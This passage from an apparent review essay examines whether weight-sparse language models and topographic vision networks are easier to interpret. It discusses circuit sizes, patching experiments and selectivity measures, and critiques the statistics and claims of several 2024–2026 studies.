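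The models were tested on 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of units that could do it with all other units frozen at their average activity. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task is to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (points where the network reads, computes or writes a value) and nine connections. In the first feedforward layer, one unit detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. Later, an attention head uses the first unit's output as a key to find the opening mark, and the second unit's output as a value to copy the mark's type to the end of the text.

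Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realized that this average should shrink as the text gets longer. Suppose the threshold is 15%. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens make 20%, so the model correctly closes a nested list with two brackets. Two among 40 make only 5%, so it should close a long nested list with only one. The full model did make this mistake. It also made the opposite mistake when an earlier comment contained an unmatched bracket, as the circuit implied. The researchers had used the circuit to predict failures on inputs that they had not used to find it. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on the long lists.

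The researchers also used a sparse model to change an ordinary model's behaviour. They trained the two models together and learned a translation between their activity. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and translated that change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second example, with a different signal, worked less well.

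This work goes further than anything yet done with BIMT by the standard of prediction and change, and it does so without geometry. But the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and a researcher needed about a day to understand each circuit. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists both scale and the amount of computation as obstacles.

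Small circuits can also be misleading. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Circuits were usually smaller in sparse models, although the difference was less clear on one of three tasks. But the search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, following a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

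In another of Drori's tests, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The two people were always of opposite sex in the examples used to find the circuit, so choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person worked just as well. Many of the circuits used this shortcut and failed almost completely when both people were of the same sex. The full model was right 81% of the time in such cases, so it must have been using another method. Drori attributes the failure to the search method rather than sparse training. Nainani's circuits may have the same problem, because they also came from a narrow set of paired inputs. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) found that deleting weights from vision transformers after training made the wiring more modular but left the circuits for individual classes no smaller.

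Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied one weight at a time without choosing a task in advance. They gave a language model the places in a text where removing the weight changed the transformer's predictions most, and the model wrote a short rule for when the weight matters. They then removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. For a rule to count as good, keeping the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and keeping it only in the remaining places could undo at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on new text.

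Such rules existed for 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from the code model of Gao and colleagues and for 9.6% in a sparse story model. The figure was 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same design as the story model and 0.4% in another ordinary language model. In the closest comparison, sparsity thus made a single weight about six times as likely to have a short, reliable description. Still, most of the sampled weights had no such rule in any of the models. Running the same test on a network trained with BIMT and on an L1 network with equally few weights would show whether penalizing distance makes individual connections easier to describe.

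## Does topography make large vision models easier to interpret?

Topography could make a vision model easier to interpret in three ways. Placing similar units together makes a picture of a layer's activity easier to read, because it shows patches instead of scattered dots. Each unit might also represent a single concept. Finally, each patch might function as a distinct part of the model, so that switching it off or altering it has a predictable effect. None of these guarantees the others. A smooth map can consist of units that all respond to the same confusing mixture of concepts, and a group of units can control a behaviour even if they lie far apart.

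*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires explanations that people can understand, test in controlled experiments and use to change the model's behavior precisely. A smooth map alone does not show what to test or change.

### Why single units are hard to label

*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) points out that units in vision models are often polysemantic, meaning that one unit responds to several concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as fur or wheels) than it has units because each feature has its own pattern of activity across many units.

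Two units, for example, can hold three features. Suppose fur produces the activity (1, 0), wheels produce (−0.5, 0.87) and text produces (−0.5, −0.87). To read off a feature, the next layer multiplies each unit's activity by the matching number in that feature's pattern, adds the products and sets negative results to zero. For an image with only fur, the sums are 1 for fur and −0.5 for each of the others, so only fur remains. For an image with fur and wheels, the activity is (0.5, 0.87) and both features come out at half strength, so the scheme works well only if features rarely occur together. The first unit is part of all three patterns, so no single label fits it.

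A spatial loss does not undo this mixing, because the loss is low when neighbouring units have nearly the same weights and so carry nearly the same mixture. In the seRNNs, the spatial penalty was even associated with less specialized units.

Sparse autoencoders try to recover the separate features after training. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that turns a layer's activity h into a longer list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activity from the list. Its training loss is:

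loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

where ĥ is the rebuilt activity. In the example, an ideal autoencoder would have three features for the two units and would turn an image of fur into (1, 0, 0). *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) notes that the L1 term suppresses weaker features. Top-k autoencoders instead keep only the k strongest features and set the rest to zero. In both cases the original network stays as it was.

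### A topographic vision transformer under test

Ranka and colleagues tested whether topography changed single units, autoencoder features or the effects of altering groups of units. They trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet-100, a set of 126,688 photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. A vision transformer cuts an image into squares and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. In each of the network's 12 blocks, they arranged the 384 output units of the attention layer on a 16 by 24 sheet and penalized squared differences between the weights of adjacent units. They trained three networks, from different random starts, at each of three penalty strengths.

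To test groups of units, they used activation patching in the middle of the network:

1. Choose a category and find the 16 units that respond to it most.
2. Copy their activity from a run on an image from that category into a run on an image from another category.
3. Measure how much the network's output score changes, in either direction.
4. Do the same with 16 random units, and divide the first change by the second.

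The table gives averages. The patching ratio and the distance cover 20 categories in each of the three networks.

| Penalty strength (α) | Accuracy | Patching ratio | Distance between the 16 units | Selectivity of single units | Active autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.2% | 1.68 | 10.60 | 0.234 | 1,274 |
| 0.1 | 61.4% | 2.27 | 10.53 | 0.235 | 1,306 |
| 1.0 | 59.6% | 2.79 | 9.95 | 0.236 | 1,134 |

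With the strong penalty, patching a category's most active units had 2.79 times the effect of patching random ones, compared with 1.68 times without topography. Ranka and colleagues conclude that topographic training concentrates a category's influence in local clusters but leaves single units as mixed as they are without it.

### The influential units are not a patch

The researchers chose the 16 units in the patching test by activity and checked afterwards where they were on the sheet. Even with the strong penalty, these influential units were scattered across almost the whole sheet. They were on average 9.95 grid steps apart, only 6.1% less than in the ordinary network. Randomly chosen units would average 10.6 steps apart, and a compact 4 by 4 block about 2.1.

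The results with the weak penalty cast further doubt on the link to topography. This penalty raised the patching ratio from 1.68 to 2.27, more than half of the full increase, without bringing the units measurably closer together (p = 0.66). Something other than clustering must have caused at least that part of the increase. One possible cause is that a few units became especially active, wherever they were in the layer. This would raise the ratio because patching changes the output more when a unit's activity differs more between the two images. Comparing the 16 units with equally active units from elsewhere in the layer would test this.

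The ratio can also rise because the random units lose influence. Ranka and colleagues report the two changes separately only for the strong penalty, using one category per network. Patching the active units changed the score by 0.89 to 1.28, and patching random units changed it by 0.34 to 0.40. Even if the whole change favoured the patched-in category, it would multiply that category's odds by only about 2.4 to 3.6. A probability of 1% would rise to between 2% and 4%. This effect is far too small to make the network recognize the category, although Ranka and colleagues call the clusters causally sufficient.

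The statistical significance depends on whether one counts categories or networks as independent cases. Treating the 20 categories in each of the three topographic networks as 60 independent cases gives p < 0.0001, but categories within one network share all its weights, so they aren't independent. Comparing the three topographic networks with their three ordinary counterparts gives p = 0.082. With so few networks, a real effect could easily miss significance, and all three topographic averages (2.53, 2.89 and 2.97) were well above the ordinary networks' average. It is reasonable to believe that the ratio rose, but it is not yet reasonable to believe that topography produced local circuits.

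In a smaller, four-layer transformer, the ratio was 1.19 without a penalty, 1.42 with the weak penalty and 1.12 with the strong one. Ranka and colleagues suggest that such clusters may need a deeper network. They trained only one small network per setting, so the differences may also be due to chance.

### What the selectivity score can miss

For single units, the researchers measured how evenly a unit's activity was spread over the 100 categories:

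selectivity = (H_max − H) / H_max

H is the entropy of that spread, and H_max is the entropy of a perfectly even spread. A unit that responds to only one category scores 1, and one that responds equally to ten categories scores 0.5. The average score is about 0.235 with or without the penalty, which corresponds to an equal response to roughly 34 categories. The share of units scoring above 0.5 rose from 0.26% to 0.78%, but in a layer of 384 units that is a rise from one unit to three.

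Category selectivity is not quite the same as monosemanticity. A unit that responded only to bananas and ambulances would score 0.85 despite having two unrelated meanings, while a unit that detected fur would score low because many animals have fur. Ranka and colleagues acknowledge that their measure could miss units for textures or parts. *Beyond the Hard Budget* instead uses the Monosemanticity Score, which measures how similar a unit's most strongly activating images are to one another. This score doesn't depend on categories, so the fur detector could score high.

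The autoencoder results are harder to interpret. With the strong penalty, the number of active features fell by 11%, and the share of dead features, which are almost never active, rose from 0.2% to 3.8%. The researchers take both changes as signs of less superposition. But a less accurate network may simply represent less, and accuracy statistically accounts for 72% of the variation in active features across the nine networks. This does not prove that lower accuracy caused the drop in active features, since the strong penalty lowered both. Comparing networks of equal accuracy would help separate these explanations. Dead features could also be wasted capacity in the autoencoder.

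The count has a more basic problem. The paper describes a Top-k autoencoder with k set to 32, which can have at most 32 features active at a time, but it reports more than 1,100. The main figures may instead come from an autoencoder like the one in an appendix, which had an L1 penalty and 1,536 features and gave similar counts. Either way, more than half of the features were active at once, so the autoencoder was not very sparse. Low selectivity is expected in that case, and the features in the appendix scored only 0.02 to 0.03, equivalent to responding evenly to about 90 categories. A properly sparse autoencoder might still find a difference between the networks.

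The results also don't carry over directly to TopoNets, which would need a separate patching test. Ranka and colleagues use the name TopoLoss and credit the TopoNets paper to Khosla, Murty, Tuckute and Kanwisher. But Deb and colleagues wrote that paper, and their loss, which relies on blurring, is different. They also applied it to the feedforward layers of their vision transformer rather than to attention.

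### Removing a patch or a list of units

Tests that deliberately damage a network give clearer effects. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, suppressing Topo-Omni's most face-selective units almost abolished face identification, while suppressing units for bodies, scenes or objects left it nearly intact. Driving the units for those other categories had much weaker effects than driving the face units.

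To suppress the units in that experiment, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the difference between each unit's average response to faces and its average response to everything else. This pushes a unit's activity towards the pattern for "not a face", which could disrupt the rest of the network more than silencing the unit would. One could run the same interventions on the version trained without the spatial loss, but the researchers do not report doing so.

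In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) did this kind of experiment on an AlexNet whose features were not arranged in a map. They trained it without labels and used test images to find units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words. Then they set all the units selective for one of these to zero and measured how well a simple classifier could still recognize the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

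ImageNet has no face category, but silencing the face units made the model worse at recognizing several dog breeds and things often pictured with people, such as seat belts. In the ten most affected categories, the share of images with the right answer among the model's top five guesses fell by an average of 53.2 percentage points. Silencing the scene units raised it by 2.4 points in the same categories. Prince and colleagues used separate images to choose the categories and to measure the damage, so selection alone cannot explain the gap. Silencing the same number of random units did not produce this pattern.

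The effects were also partly predictable. The more strongly a category activated a group of units in the intact network, the more its recognition suffered after those units were removed, with an average correlation of −0.57. Damage can therefore be selective and predictable without topography. Selectivity also doesn't always mean that a unit is useful. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that removing such units from one layer improved classification.

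Researchers have to choose units by position to find out what the layout contributes. Blauch and colleagues did this when they switched off circular areas of the Interactive Topographic Network. The damage was greatest in the targeted cluster's own domain, and Carnegie Mellon University described the effect on other domains as small.

In an earlier version of the All-TNN work, Lu and colleagues switched off half the units in regions where preferences were uniform, and the network kept 91% of its accuracy. But the map of preferences does not show what those regions compute.

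*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* includes a test that depends even more directly on position. Simulated stimulation at face-selective points on a TDANN's sheet sometimes added a face to the picture reconstructed from the network's activity, but stimulation at control points with low face selectivity did not reliably do so. The map helped predict the kind of change, at least in the published examples.

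Unlike an electrode, a program can change any list of units equally easily, however scattered they are. A compact patch therefore helps researchers studying an artificial network only if it leads them to choose better units than a list would.

### Maps drawn after training

Researchers who only want a picture can arrange a network's units after training, without changing its accuracy. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (Krug, Ratul and colleagues, 2022) averages each unit's activity over groups of images, such as pictures of trousers, and subtracts the average over all groups. A layout program then places units with similar activity close together. A second program spreads them evenly, because gaps would enlarge some coloured areas and make it look as if most units were active. The best of the 11 layout methods compared in the paper began with UMAP, a common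 technique for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions.

To test the maps, they relabelled 90% of the T-shirts in a set of test images as trousers. The map for images labelled "trousers" that the network misclassified closely resembled the map for correctly classified T-shirts, which pointed to the false labels. A table of the network's errors would probably have revealed them too, since it would have shown many "trousers" classified as T-shirts.

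The maps are more useful when there is no such table. In VGG16, an image network that others often build on, maps for faces from seven racial categories were easier to tell apart than maps for random groups. Krug and colleagues treat this as a reason to test later applications for bias, not as proof that they are biased. They also say the maps alone do not explain a network's decisions.

*TopoAct* (2019) maps the activity in an image classifier rather than its units. It draws the responses to 300,000 photographs as a graph, which can show branches and loops that ordinary flat layouts tend to hide.

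Flat layouts can also mislead. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied about 65,000 autoencoder features from each layer of a language model. UMAP distorted the distance between two features for music albums that were each other's nearest neighbours in the original data. Their alternative draws small, overlapping groups of features as linked nodes. One node grouped sugar, honey and bee, on the border between food and animals. However, they rely on automatically written descriptions of the features, and many autoencoder features still mix several concepts.

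A flat sheet cannot always place features at distances that match their similarity. For example, four equally similar features cannot all be the same distance apart. At the corners of a square, the diagonals are 1.41 times as long as the sides. A map drawn after training therefore misplaces some features, whereas a spatial loss can change the features themselves so that they fit the sheet better. In the networks of Ranka and colleagues, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in activity fell from 167 to 142 with the strong penalty.

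Such maps leave the network's representations unchanged. Deb and colleagues count this as a drawback, but it is an advantage for interpretation because the maps describe the network people actually use. The same network can also have several maps, each suited to a different question.

### Similar neighbours and the search for circuits

A sceptic can object that knowing which units respond similarly doesn't explain how the network computes. A patch of face units shows where the network responds to faces, but not which signals from earlier layers make it respond or how later layers use the result. Units that work together may also respond differently. In the sparse language model's circuit for closing quotation marks, one unit detected any quotation mark and another distinguished single from double. A loss that favours similar neighbours wouldn't specifically encourage placing those two side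 by side.

Supporters can reply that a map is useful if it narrows the search, even if it explains nothing. Finding face-selective units takes little compute, because researchers can record every unit's response to an image in a single run of the network. Interventions take more, since each one needs its own run. On a sheet of 384 units, a researcher could patch 24 blocks of 16 units and then examine only the most influential blocks, instead of patching every unit separately.

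This shortcut works only if the important units lie in the same blocks. In the networks of Ranka and colleagues, a category's 16 most active units were so scattered that a typical block would contain about one of them. Topo-Omni's large clusters are more promising, as are the separate modules in small game-playing networks with a wiring penalty.

Even if a topographic map has good clusters, a researcher could do without topographic training by grouping the units of an ordinary network by how similarly they respond, then patching each group. Ranka and colleagues list a self-organizing map fitted after training as a control for future work. For a fair comparison, the two networks should be equally accurate and the groups equally large, and the researcher should predict the effect of each intervention on new images before running it. If neighbourhoods on the trained map gave no better predictions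 than groups found after training, interpretability would be little reason to accept a loss of accuracy.
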